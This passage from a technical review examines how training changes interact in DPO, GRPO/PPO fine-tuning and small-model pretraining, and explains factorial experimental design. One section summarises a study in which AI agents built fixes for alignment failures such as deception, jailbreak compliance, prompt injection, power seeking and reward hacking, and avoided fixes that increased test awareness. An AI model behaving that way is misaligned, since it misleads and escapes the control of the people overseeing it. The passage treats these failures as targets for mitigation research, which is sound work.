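Validation loss, the loss on preference pairs held out of training, is a poor shortcut for choosing between combinations. Mahadik and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with benchmark scores. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) offers a possible reason. In two of its runs with the same product of learning rate and $\beta$, the validation losses differed by at most 0.0017 after the first pass, but one model had moved more than three times as far from the reference, as measured by KL divergence. This would happen if each step's size depended on the learning rate but not on $\beta$, for instance because the recipe caps the gradient. Tripling the learning rate would then triple the change in log-probabilities, and dividing $\beta$ by three would keep the logit and the loss the same.

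Other changes also shift the best settings. *Pre-DPO* (2025) replaces the usual reference model with one that guides training, and generally needs a larger $\beta$ than DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) tuned two DPO variants on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and found different best settings for another model family, a difference that its theory does not predict. On Zephyr, one variant's win rate ranged from 11.7% to 23.4% depending on a single setting, compared with 15.1% before preference tuning, so a badly tuned version would look harmful in a four-run test.

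### Combined fixes for unwanted behaviours

Almost all of these experiments measure helpfulness or mathematical ability. Developers also fine-tune models to reduce behaviours such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and deception, and they need to know whether separate fixes still work when combined.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop fixes for ten such failures. These were sycophancy, deception, compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. In the main experiments, the agents worked on one failure at a time and reduced all ten. They rejected any method that clearly reduced general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following. These experiments do not show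 how the fixes combine, partly because the target models differed. For example, the sycophancy fix was for a Qwen model and the deception fix was for a Gemma model.

Chen and colleagues then had agents try to fix all ten failures at once in three larger models. One was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which the agent could change only by creating training data. The agent rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware of being tested. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model. So one recipe can improve many behaviours together, but the main results do not show whether the fixes interact, because they do not compare separate fixes with the same fixes combined on one model.

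Chen and colleagues chose joint training because fixing one failure can worsen another, which is a side effect rather than an interaction. Suppose a sycophancy fix raises the rate of unnecessary refusals by 3 points and a jailbreak fix raises it by 5. Both fixes have side effects. If together they raise the rate by 8 points, they do not interact on that scale, but if they raise it by 15, they do. Rejecting every solution that worsens a behaviour guards against both problems but does not show which one occurred.

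Combining benchmark scores can also create an apparent interaction. For each single failure, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. This rewards methods that improve every benchmark, because a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. Suppose fix A closes half the gap on one benchmark and none on another, and fix B does the reverse. Each fix scores 0 alone and the two together score 0.5, a contrast of +0.5, even though neither benchmark shows any interaction. A test of combined fixes should therefore report each behaviour separately.

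The agents' methods grew more complex over time and also scored higher, so complexity correlated with score overall. Among methods from the same stage of a run, however, the correlation weakened or reversed. The overall correlation is therefore not evidence that the added parts caused the improvement.

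## Pairs of changes tested in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

A KL penalty and a divided advantage should interact, based on the algebra of the loss functions. Testing this prediction requires many runs of all four combinations (neither change, each one alone, and both), which takes little compute only for very small models. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran this experiment on language models with about 10 million parameters.

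### A KL penalty with a divided advantage

The researchers trained their models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles, then fine-tuned them with GRPO. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time, unless the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work.

Before each run, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the starting model's probabilities to calculate the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switches and wins. With their main recipe, a run had even odds of learning the switch when this number was about 35. To measure how much a training change hinders learning the switch, they estimated the factor by which it raises the number needed for even odds, using 70 runs per recipe.

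| Recipe | Successful groups needed, relative to the main recipe |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 1 |
| KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ | About 1.5 |
| Advantage divided by the group's standard deviation | About 1.5 |
| Both | About 1 |

Each change slows learning when used alone but speeds it up when the other is present. The interaction contrast is about $1 - 1.5 - 1.5 + 1 = -1$, where lower is better. If the two slowdowns had multiplied, the combined recipe would have needed 2.25 times as many groups as the baseline.

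The separate effects of the two changes are less certain than their interaction. On the curve fitted to the main runs, a 1.5-fold effect lowers the chance of learning the switch from 49% to 31% when the expected number of successful groups per run is 35. Even if all 70 runs of each recipe had been at that point, the difference would be only a little over two standard errors. The interaction is more certain because, on a logarithmic scale, it is twice as large as either separate effect, but its standard error is only 1.4 times as large.

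The effective-KL account, in which dividing the advantage by the standard deviation $s$ reduces the penalty's weight to $\beta s$, explains part of the result. It correctly predicts that the penalty does less harm when the advantage is divided. The penalty weakens most in large groups, because with one winner, $s$ is 0.43 in the tested groups of 4 attempts and 0.06 in those of 256. But even if the penalty became negligible, the division alone would still make the combined recipe about 1.5 worse, so the account doesn't explain why adding the penalty to the division helps.

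The penalty may help because it preserves rare behaviour. The starting model gave the hammer a small probability, and training removed between a quarter and a half of it in runs with too few successes. A moderate pull towards the starting model could protect that probability until the hammer succeeds, while a stronger pull would also stop it from growing. If so, the best $\beta$ should be higher with the division than without it, which a sweep over $\beta$ could test.

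This explanation also assumes that the penalty is in the loss. However, the researchers cite InstructGPT for the penalty, and its developers subtracted it from the reward. If the researchers did the same before dividing, the effective weight would stay at $\beta$, and the result would need a different explanation. They also set $\beta$ to 1, 25 times the common value of 0.04, as a stress test. At 0.04, the penalty might be too weak for the same experiment to detect any interaction.

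### KL estimators and their placement

The choice of whether to put the KL penalty in the reward or the loss also interacts with the penalty's formula. Developers cannot compute the KL divergence exactly because it sums over every possible answer, so they estimate it from the tokens the model generates. Let $r$ be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. One common estimator, K1, is $-\log r$. Another, K3, is $r - 1 - \log r$, which usually varies less and is never negative. Both equal the true divergence on average.

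Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried both estimators in both places while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Stable | Unstable |
| K3 | Collapsed | Stable |

Replacing K1 with K3 causes a collapse in one recipe and stabilises training in the other. The effect clearly reverses, but the size of the difference can't be calculated because the outcomes are categories.

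The gradients explain most of the pattern. When K1 is in the loss, its gradient is that of the token's log-probability, which averages to zero over the model's own samples, so the term adds noise but no penalty. When K3 is in the reward, it penalises a token whose probability has fallen below the reference, which pushes that probability down further. K1 in the reward is negative for such a token, so it raises the reward and pulls the probability back up. K3 in the loss also fails to give the gradient of the intended divergence, but for a single token its average gradient is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the model, which still pulls the model back toward the reference.

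Training with K1 in the loss was unstable at some values of $\beta$, with no simple pattern. Of the four values tested, from 0.05 to 1, training was unstable at 0.1 and 1 with Qwen, and at every value except 0.1 with Llama. Which runs fail probably depends partly on chance, as one would expect from a term that adds only noise.

Whether a recipe needs a KL penalty may depend on how much it reuses data. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ from GRPO made the error rise during training when the only reward came at the end of an answer. The proposed explanation is that the recipe makes several passes over each batch, and the penalty keeps the model close to the version that generated the batch. Shah and colleagues also found that a penalty can stabilise training on answers from an older version of the model. By contrast, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues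 (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, saw no significant gain from a penalty and dropped it. These experiments differ in model, task and reference, so confirming the interaction would require testing the penalty directly with different numbers of updates per batch.

### Loss averaging and the learning rate

Auzina and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to play Twenty Questions, in which the model finds a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. To make the comparison with their GRPO baseline fair, they tested the baseline with two ways of averaging the loss at two learning rates. They measured success rates on words held out of training.

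| Model | Averaging | Rate $10^{-5}$ (%) | Rate $3\times10^{-5}$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Within each game first | 20.21 | 24.36 |
| 4 billion parameters | Over all tokens | 21.07 | 21.54 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Within each game first | 16.54 | 15.85 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Over all tokens | 12.24 | 12.50 |

On the 4B model, token averaging leads by 0.9 points at the lower rate and trails by 2.8 at the higher one, so the contrast is −3.7. On the 1.7B model, it trails by 3 to 4 points at both rates, and the contrast is +1.0.

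Given the 4B scores, the order of tuning would determine which recipe a developer chooses. Suppose a developer starts with the lower learning rate and averaging within games. If they test token averaging first, they would adopt it for its 0.9-point gain, and raising the learning rate would then bring the score to 21.54. If they raise the learning rate first, they would reach 24.36 and then reject token averaging.

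The reversal is less certain than the contrast because it depends on the 0.9-point lead. The reported standard deviation for the best 4B recipe is 1.2 points over eight attempts at each word. If this measures variation between attempts, the average of eight has a standard error of about 0.4. The lead is then about one and a half times its own standard error, while the contrast of −3.7 is, in size, more than four times its own. Auzina and colleagues report no repeated training runs for these tables, so neither calculation includes variation between training seeds.

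Token averaging plausibly matters in this game because failed games run for all 20 turns and so get more weight than successful ones, which end early. This does not explain why the better method depends on the learning rate in one model but not in the other.

### A critic and a credit rule that reinforce each other

The paired test with the best-measured contrast concerns PPO's critic, a second network that predicts rewards. PPO uses these predictions to estimate how much each token contributed to the outcome. A prediction error late in an answer also affects the estimates for earlier tokens, but its weight shrinks with each token in between.

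In *Let Credit Follow Computation*, Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026) changed both the credit rule and the critic. Their credit rule varies the shrinkage factor from token to token, according to how narrowly the model's attention focuses on earlier text. Their critic reuses the language model's internal activations and attention. They compared these with a fixed factor of 0.61 (the average of the varying factor) and a standard critic. They trained Qwen3-4B with five seeds per combination and tested it on 500 mathematics problems.

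| Credit rule | Critic | Final accuracy (%) | Variance explained by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Standard | 52.6 | −0.15 |
| Varying | Standard | 55.2 | −0.08 |
| Fixed | New | 56.4 | 0.45 |
| Varying | New | 61.4 | 0.52 |

The varying rule adds 2.6 points with the standard critic and 5.0 with the new one, a difference of 2.4 points (95% interval 1.9 to 2.9). A critic with negative explained variance predicts worse than a constant would. The varying rule would gain less from such predictions because it can only redistribute the critic's errors.

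Using the same five seeds for all four combinations made the contrast much more precise. The reported intervals imply that each score varied by about 0.5 points between seeds. If the four runs had varied independently, the contrast would have varied by about 1 point, but it varied by only about 0.4.

Variation of 0.5 points is two or three problems out of 500, which is surprisingly little for reinforcement learning. The design may also favour the full method, because Shi and colleagues chose the learning rate and KL weight for that combination on the same 500 problems, then used those values for the other three combinations. Tuning each combination separately could shrink the contrast.

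The result may also depend on other parts of the recipe. All four combinations used a warm-up for the critic and a controller that adjusted the learning rate and clipping when training became unstable. A separate test omitted these protections, halved the KL weight and used two seeds. In that test, the full method peaked at 57.2% and fell to 44.6% after 150 steps, whereas with the protections it lost only 0.3 points from its peak. Shi and colleagues have good evidence that the two changes reinforce each other in a stabilised recipe, but the interaction could be quite different in an unstable one.

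### Early stopping with GRPO

Two remedies for the same failure often overlap, but Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, studied a case where there was reason to expect they would not. Lin trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems in ten rounds of 20 steps. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO or GRPO, accuracy typically rose and then fell within a round. Lin tested replacing REINFORCE with GRPO, and also tested two ways of controlling the rounds. Early stopping carries forward the best checkpoint of each round and ends the next round soon after the step where the previous one peaked. CARE, a memory system, decides after each round whether to continue, shorten the next round or go back.

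| Model | Control | REINFORCE (%) | GRPO (%) | Contrast with no control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 11.8 | 20.7 | |
| 7 billion parameters | Early stopping | 22.2 | 17.0 | −14.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | CARE | 13.8 | 20.4 | −2.3 |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 4.9 | 6.8 | |
| 3 billion parameters | CARE | 9.5 | 4.7 | −6.7 |

The scores are accuracies after the last round. The early-stopping rows use three seeds and the others four or five.

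Lin expected early stopping to help GRPO, because GRPO had barely reduced the drop in accuracy within a round. On the 7B model, the average drop from peak to end was 17.6 points with REINFORCE and 16.5 with GRPO. But GRPO with early stopping scored below either change alone. Most of the shortfall comes from one seed, which had been at 33% or more for three rounds and ended the last round at zero. The published intervals and the three seed scores give the contrast of −14.1 points a standard error of about 10 points, so this test is inconclusive.

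The other two seeds ended 2.7 and 3.7 points above GRPO alone. Lin describes early stopping as additive in those cases, but the gains are too small to be additive by the definition of an interaction contrast. Early stopping gained 10.4 points with REINFORCE, so additive gains would put the combination at about 31%, whereas the two successful seeds averaged 25.5%. If the remedies do combine, these scores are more consistent with partly overlapping effects than with additive ones.

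The 3B result is stronger evidence of an interaction, although early stopping with GRPO was the pair Lin set out to test. CARE gained 4.6 points with REINFORCE (95% interval 0.4 to 8.9) and lost about 2 with GRPO (−5.0 to +0.5). The difference between these effects, GRPO minus REINFORCE, is about two and a half standard errors below zero. Intervals resampled from four or five seeds tend to be too narrow, so the true margin is probably smaller. "GRPO" in this experiment also combines two changes, because Lin switched on both group-relative rewards and a setting for training on slightly older data.

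### Effects on entropy and answer length

Interactions can be easier to measure in a model's behaviour during training than in its final accuracy. Park and colleagues proved that, to a first approximation, the change in entropy from one update is the sum of separate terms for the rewards, the lower clipping limit and the upper clipping limit. In that approximation, the two limits do not interact over one step. But the size of each clipping term depends on how often the model's probabilities cross that limit. Changing one limit alters those probabilities in later steps, so the two limits may interact over a whole run.

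Some changes have an effect only when the recipe also includes another choice. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) tests adding the same constant to every advantage. With exact sampling, the constant should have no average effect, for the same reason that K1 in the loss adds no penalty. But many recipes generate answers by truncated sampling, which leaves out unlikely tokens. Raising the probability of every sampled token then takes probability away from the tokens that are never sampled, and entropy falls. In the experiments, entropy changed by −0.107 per step for each unit of net advantage under truncated sampling, and by 0.001 (standard error 0.003) under exact sampling.

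This could matter for loss averaging and filtering, because both can leave a batch whose weighted advantages no longer sum to zero. Their effect on entropy might then depend on the sampling method, which many ablations treat as a detail of data generation. The experiment measured entropy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would change.

Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can also cancel the weight of another reward term. Suppose four correct answers earn 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 because of a small length penalty. Without the division, their advantages range from +0.015 to −0.015. With it, they range from +1.34 to −1.34, and halving the penalty changes nothing because the standard deviation also halves. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), adding a length penalty to GRPO made answers shrink so quickly that the model optimized for length instead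 of accuracy, so the researchers abandoned GRPO. A filter that discards groups with only correct answers would remove these cases, so the problem might appear in one recipe and not in another.

The same division magnifies noise when a learned reward model gives slightly different scores to equally good answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved quality and diversity with such a reward model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise. The task also differed between the two cases, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a four-run test on one set of prompts.

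### Missing combinations, seeds and model size

Testing whether two choices interact requires results for all four combinations, even if the conclusion is that they don't. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared methods that train only a small number of added or existing weights. With DAPO, DoRA scored 46.6% and the standard method, LoRA, scored 42.5%. LoRA scored 40.5% with GRPO and 42.0% with Dr. GRPO, a variant without length normalisation or division by the standard deviation. Yin and colleagues concluded that the best method probably carries over between algorithms. But their published table varies the algorithm only for LoRA, so it does not show whether DoRA's 4-point lead would grow, shrink or reverse under GRPO or Dr. GRPO.

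*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) describes a test, outside reinforcement learning, of whether batch size and model depth interact. After running three seeds per combination, the researchers predicted in writing that ten new seeds would give a positive interaction with a 95% interval excluding zero. The estimate was positive, but the interval included zero. By that standard, the three-seed test of early stopping with GRPO is far too small, and the learning-rate tables for Twenty Questions are a reason to run a larger test.

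Model size also limits how far these results can be applied. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues have the most runs on the KL penalty and divided advantage, but the smallest models. Increasing the size from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters made no detectable difference to how many successful groups a run needed. However, they varied size in the main recipe, without the penalty or the division, so this does not show that the interaction is independent of size. Their models also have a vocabulary of only 108 tokens and play one kind of game.

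A contrast measured on one model may not hold for another about twice its size. The averaging contrast changed sign between Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and CARE's contrast with GRPO was clearer at 3 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Seed noise may account for some of these differences. The mechanisms probably transfer between models better than specific numbers do, such as the number of successful groups a run needs.

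## Factorial experiments that test many combinations

Five training changes form ten pairs, which a developer could test with 16 runs: the baseline, each change alone, and each pair together. Each pair's interaction contrast would then use only four runs. A factorial experiment varies all the changes at once and uses all 16 runs in every contrast, which halves the standard error.

### Full designs and plus-minus coding

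A full factorial design for $k$ changes runs all $2^k$ combinations. Statisticians code each change as −1 when off and +1 when on, so each run is a row of signs. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, work through an example with three factors, here called A, B and C.

| A | B | C | A × C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | + | 2 |
| + | − | − | − | 10 |
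| − | + | − | + | 8 |
| + | + | − | − | 12 |
| − | − | + | − | 6 |
| + | − | + | + | 8 |
| − | + | + | − | 6 |
| + | + | + | + | 4 |

The main effect of A is the average score of the four runs with A on minus the average of the four with A off, or 8.5 − 5.5 = 3. The interaction between A and C is the average score of the runs where the product of their signs is plus, minus the average of those where it is minus, or 5.5 − 8.5 = −3. Averaged over both settings of B, switching on A raises the score from 5 to 11 without C but leaves it at 6 with C. Adding C therefore reduces A's gain from 6 to 0. This change of −6 is the interaction contrast, which is twice the interaction effect of −3.

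Every effect follows the same formula. For $N$ runs with scores $y_i$, and signs $z_i$ from the relevant column,

$$e = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,y_i.$$

Multiplying three columns gives a three-way interaction, which measures how the interaction between two changes depends on a third.

### Why every run informs every effect

Each run has a plus or a minus for every change, so it contributes to the estimate of every effect. Each estimated effect is the difference between two averages of $N/2$ runs. If runs vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate has variance $4\sigma^2/N$, or $\sigma^2/4$ with 16 runs.

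A one-at-a-time ablation of five changes has six configurations. Splitting 16 runs evenly gives each configuration about 2.7 runs, and the estimated difference between one change and the baseline then has a variance of about $0.75\sigma^2$. Giving the baseline a larger share of the runs reduces this only to about $0.65\sigma^2$. Matching the factorial's precision with an even split would take 48 runs.

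| Design for five changes | Configurations | Variance of a main effect, 16 runs | Pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 6 | about $0.75\sigma^2$ | None |
| Half fraction | 16 | $0.25\sigma^2$ | All ten, if interactions among three or more changes are negligible |
| Full factorial | 32 | Needs at least 32 runs, which give $0.125\sigma^2$ | All ten |

However, the two kinds of design estimate different quantities, because a main effect is a change's average effect over combinations of the other changes, not its gain over the baseline. If interactions are small, the two quantities are nearly equal and the factorial estimate is more precise.

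### Half fractions, aliasing and resolution

A half fraction runs half of the combinations. For five changes, a developer writes out all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, then sets the sign of E to the product of the other four. The column for E is then the same as the column for the four-way interaction ABCD, so no analysis of those 16 runs can separate the two effects, a problem called aliasing. The product of all five signs is plus in every run, so each effect shares its column with the product of the changes it leaves out. For example, A shares a column with BCDE, and AB shares one with CDE.

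Another of Box and Hunter's examples, a half fraction of a four-factor design, shows how aliasing can mislead. Its eight runs gave only the sum of the AB and CD interactions, which was −1.6. A researcher who assumed that C and D do not interact would have attributed all of it to AB. The other eight combinations gave +0.8 for AB minus CD. Together, the two halves give −0.4 for AB and −1.2 for CD, so most of the effect came from the interaction that the researcher would have assumed to be zero.

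A design's resolution, written as a Roman numeral, describes how serious its aliasing is. If two effects are aliased, the number of changes involved in one plus the number involved in the other is at least the resolution.

| Resolution | A main effect may share a column with | A pairwise interaction may share a column with |
|---|---|---|
| III | Pairwise interactions | Main effects and other pairwise interactions |
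| IV | Three-way interactions | Other pairwise interactions |
| V | Four-way interactions | Three-way interactions |

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a resolution IV design to test four additions to a coding agent: semantic search, a check before the agent finishes, a checker the agent can call while working, and a sheet of notes. Eight of the 16 combinations were run, three times each. Semantic search lowered the average score by 0.037, and none of the other additions changed it by more than 0.011. The estimated interaction between semantic search and the final check was −0.010, but the design can't separate it from the interaction between the callable checker and the notes. With a standard error of about 0.009, the estimate could also be noise.

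Ho and colleagues then had to run one more combination, because their eight did not include the one they expected to be best. Developers can sometimes avoid this extra run by choosing the half that contains the recipe they intend to use. But with an odd number of changes, the baseline and the full recipe always fall in different halves, so a developer who wants both needs an extra configuration.

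### Five changes to small language models

Sengupta applied the five-change half fraction to pretraining. The 16 configurations were each of the five changes alone, the ten combinations of three, and all five together. Each model used about 51 million parameters per token and trained on 300 million tokens. Sengupta ran each configuration with two seeds, for 32 runs in total. The table gives each change's main effect on validation loss in nats per token (nats are units based on natural logarithms). Negative values are improvements.

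| Change | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of 32 small subnetworks | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
| M: Muon, a different optimiser for most weight matrices | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| H: a recurrent memory, Gated DeltaNet, in place of six of the eight attention layers | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
| S: extra normalisation around each layer | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
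| G: a gate on the output of each attention layer | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |

Each of these effects comes from several changes made together. The expert layers roughly triple the model's total parameters, and the gate comes with narrower feed-forward layers to keep the active size about the same.

Sengupta estimated noise from five runs of the hybrid-only configuration (H) and the differences between seeds in the other 15 configurations. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0036 nats, which gives a two-seed contrast a standard error of 0.0013. With 15 comparisons, a contrast has to exceed 0.0043 to stand out from noise. The contrasts typically differ between the two seeds by about 0.0027, which implies a similar run standard deviation of about 0.0038.

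Six of the ten pairwise contrasts exceed the margin.

| Pair | Mean contrast | Shares its column with |
|---|---|---|
| M and H | +0.0122 | G, S and E |
| G and M | +0.0116 | S, E and H |
| S and E | −0.0111 | G, M and H |
| M and E | −0.0092 | G, S and H |
| G and E | −0.0068 | M, S and H |
| G and S | −0.0052 | M, E and H |

If the three-way interactions are negligible, Muon lowers the loss by 0.063 without the hybrid but only 0.038 with it, and extra normalisation lowers it by 0.008 without expert layers and 0.031 with them. Sengupta calls these interactions small, and they are small compared with the gain from expert layers. But they matter more for a modest change such as normalisation, whose benefit is nearly four times as large with expert layers.

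Fine-tuning experiments are rarely this precise. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a test of four combinations of learning rate and training data for small models that call tools. The largest effect was no bigger than the difference between two seeds of one configuration. Sengupta's noise is low partly because the measure is an average loss over more than 10 million tokens of text. A benchmark of a few hundred questions gives a much noisier score.

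### Lenth's method and its noise estimate

With one seed per configuration, a model with main effects and pairwise interactions has 16 coefficients for 16 scores, so it fits them exactly and leaves no residual variation for estimating noise. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which estimates noise from the contrasts by assuming that most reflect no real effect. Software such as the *unrepx package for R* relies on the same assumption, which statisticians call effect sparsity.

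The calculation for seed 0 has four steps:

1. The median size of the 15 contrasts is 0.0094. For pure noise, the median size is about two thirds of the standard error, so multiplying by 1.5 gives a first estimate of 0.0141.
2. Contrasts more than 2.5 times this estimate (0.035) are probably real effects, so the method sets them aside. This removes E, M and H.
3. The median size of the remaining 12 contrasts is 0.0068, and multiplying by 1.5 gives a standard error of 0.0102.
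4. A contrast from 16 single runs has a standard error of half the run standard deviation, so the implied run standard deviation is about 0.020.

That is about six times the 0.0036 that Sengupta found by repeating the runs. The 12 contrasts in the last median included extra normalisation and several interactions that reappeared with the second seed. Pure noise would have given a median of about 0.0012 instead of 0.0068. Because Lenth's method counted these real effects as noise, only the three largest contrasts exceeded its margin, and it missed the benefit of normalisation.

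Effect sparsity is a reasonable assumption when researchers screen many untested ideas, but less so for a recipe built from published improvements, since developers choose changes that someone has already found to help. For such a recipe, Lenth's method will tend to dismiss modest but real gains. Even a few repeated runs give a more trustworthy estimate of noise.

### The attention gate as a test of the fitted model

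Adding the gate alone to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 on seed 0, about as much as extra normalisation did on average. But the gate's main effect across the selected combinations was +0.0018, which is within the noise. In a one-at-a-time ablation, the gate would have looked useful despite having almost no average benefit.

Pairwise interactions could in principle explain this, if the other changes cancelled the gate's benefit. The fitted model makes a specific prediction for the gate alone. With the other four changes off, their signs are all −1, so the predicted effect is the gate's main effect minus its four pairwise contrasts (with M, S, E and H, in that order):

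$$0.0018 - (0.0116 - 0.0052 - 0.0068 + 0.0012) = +0.0010.$$

The model predicts practically no effect, whereas the measured effect was −0.019.

The model exactly reproduces the results of all 16 configurations in the design, including the gate-only one, so the whole discrepancy comes from the baseline, which is outside the selected half. The baseline's actual loss was about 0.020 higher than the model predicts. The standard error of that difference is about 0.005, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it, although the comparison uses only one seed.

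The model leaves out all 16 interactions among three or more changes (ten three-way, five four-way and one five-way). The error in the baseline is the sum of these interactions, each with a plus or minus sign. It could come from one large interaction or from 16 smaller ones of about 0.005 each with random signs. In the second case, the aliasing would matter a good deal, because each pairwise contrast contains a three-way interaction. The contrast of −0.0052 between the gate and normalisation could then be entirely a three-way effect of Muon, experts and the hybrid. Repeating the same 16 configurations with more seeds would not separate the pairwise effect from the three-way one, because they would still share a column in the design.

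The baseline also affects the paper's main conclusion, that the gains mostly combine. The published contrasts are enough to recover the seed-0 loss of each single-change run. Measured from the actual baseline, the five changes' separate gains add up to about 0.29 nats, but together the changes gained about 0.22. The difference of 0.07 is roughly four times its standard error. The gains are close to additive on average over the selected combinations, but adding up the separate gains would have overestimated the combined gain of all five changes by about a third.

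The results also do not show whether the gate belongs in the full recipe, because Sengupta did not run the configuration with the other four changes and no gate. The fitted model predicts that removing the gate would lower the loss by 0.0026, but its prediction for the baseline was off by nearly eight times that amount.

### Effects that shrink with longer training

*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) used the same 16-configuration design to find which settings matter when training lasts only minutes. The study has 613 runs, including follow-ups. The table shows the change in bits per byte of validation text (lower is better) when each setting moves from its low to its high value. The two-minute results use one seed and the others use five.

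| Setting | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, 262,144 to 524,288 tokens | +0.1847 | +0.0818 | +0.0346 |
| Depth, 6 to 8 layers | +0.1112 | +0.0568 | +0.0180 |
| Width per layer of depth, 48 to 72 | +0.1109 | +0.0441 | +0.0059 |
| Learning rate, 0.03 to 0.05 | −0.0597 | −0.0165 | −0.0045 |
| Share of training spent lowering the learning rate, 25% to 50% | +0.0448 | +0.0054 | −0.0013 |

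The penalty for a wider model fell by about 95% between 2 and 10 minutes, and the penalty for a larger batch fell by about 81%. The likely reason is that wider models and larger batches take longer per update, so they get fewer updates in two minutes. A two-minute experiment mostly measures how quickly a recipe starts to learn.

Some rankings reversed with longer training. At 10 minutes, an eight-layer model of intermediate width was behind the best six-layer configuration from the screen, at 1.096 against 1.089. At 60 minutes it was ahead, at 0.975 against 0.984. Ruling out eight layers based on the short screen would have discarded the better model. The ranking also depended on the hardware. On a second machine with a different graphics processor, the configuration that had ranked first in the screen came last of four at both 10 and 60 minutes.

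Interactions also changed with training time. In a follow-up, Chavarro Polania fixed the batch size at its lower value and ran all 16 combinations of the other four settings. The interaction contrast between depth and width fell from +0.0101 at 5 minutes of training to +0.0049 at 10, but grew from 44% to 58% of the main effect of depth. The error margins on these figures are too narrow because they come from repeats with the same seed. At 10 minutes, same-seed repeats had standard deviations of at most 0.0007, whereas changing the seed gave about 0.0025 for the best configuration and 0.014 for the worst.

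Chavarro Polania concludes that interactions are real but smaller than the main effects. However, the follow-up could not measure any interaction with batch size, the most influential setting. Adding two layers worsened results by 0.0084 at the small batch size after 10 minutes, compared with an average of 0.0180 across both batch sizes in the main screen. This implies that the extra layers would have worsened results by nearly 0.028 at the large batch size. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments with different seeding, but depth probably interacts more strongly with batch size than with width.

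A short screen of fine-tuning changes carries the same risk. A stronger KL penalty or a smaller learning rate can slow the first few hundred steps without lowering the final score, and it was similarly hard to separate learning speed from the eventual ceiling in ScaleRL's short first-stage tests. Measuring every run at two or more points takes little extra effort and shows which effects are still changing. An effect that halves between two points is a poor reason to reject a change. Short screens are better suited to finding settings that fail outright and choosing which changes deserve a longer test.

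### Choosing a design under a fixed budget

Chavarro Polania compared the factorial screen with five sets of 16 randomly chosen 10-minute runs. In three of the five sets, the best run matched or beat the best run from the screen. The best run in every set had six layers and the smaller batch size, which were also the better values in the screen. Random search found equally good recipes with the same amount of compute, so it may be enough when a developer doesn't need to know why a recipe works. The advantage of the factorial screen was that it showed which settings mattered.

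For a developer who wants to know what each change contributes, the choice of experiment depends on the question as well as the budget. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) distinguishes questions about main effects from questions about simple effects, which are the effects of one factor at a particular setting of the others. Whether a loss term usually helps is a question about a main effect, while whether it can be removed from a specific recipe is a question about a simple effect, which a leave-one-out run answers more directly than a factorial does.

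The number of changes largely determines how many configurations a developer must train to estimate both main effects and interactions. The table gives the minimum for a standard two-level design.

| Changes | Resolution III or higher | Resolution IV or higher | Resolution V or higher | Full factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
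| 7 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 128 |

Five changes are convenient to test because 16 configurations give resolution V. With seven, as in *Olmo 3*, a developer could start with 16 configurations at resolution IV, which separates main effects from pairwise interactions, and then investigate only the pairs that look important. Resolution III is risky for fine-tuning changes because a strong interaction between two of them could look like the main effect of a third.

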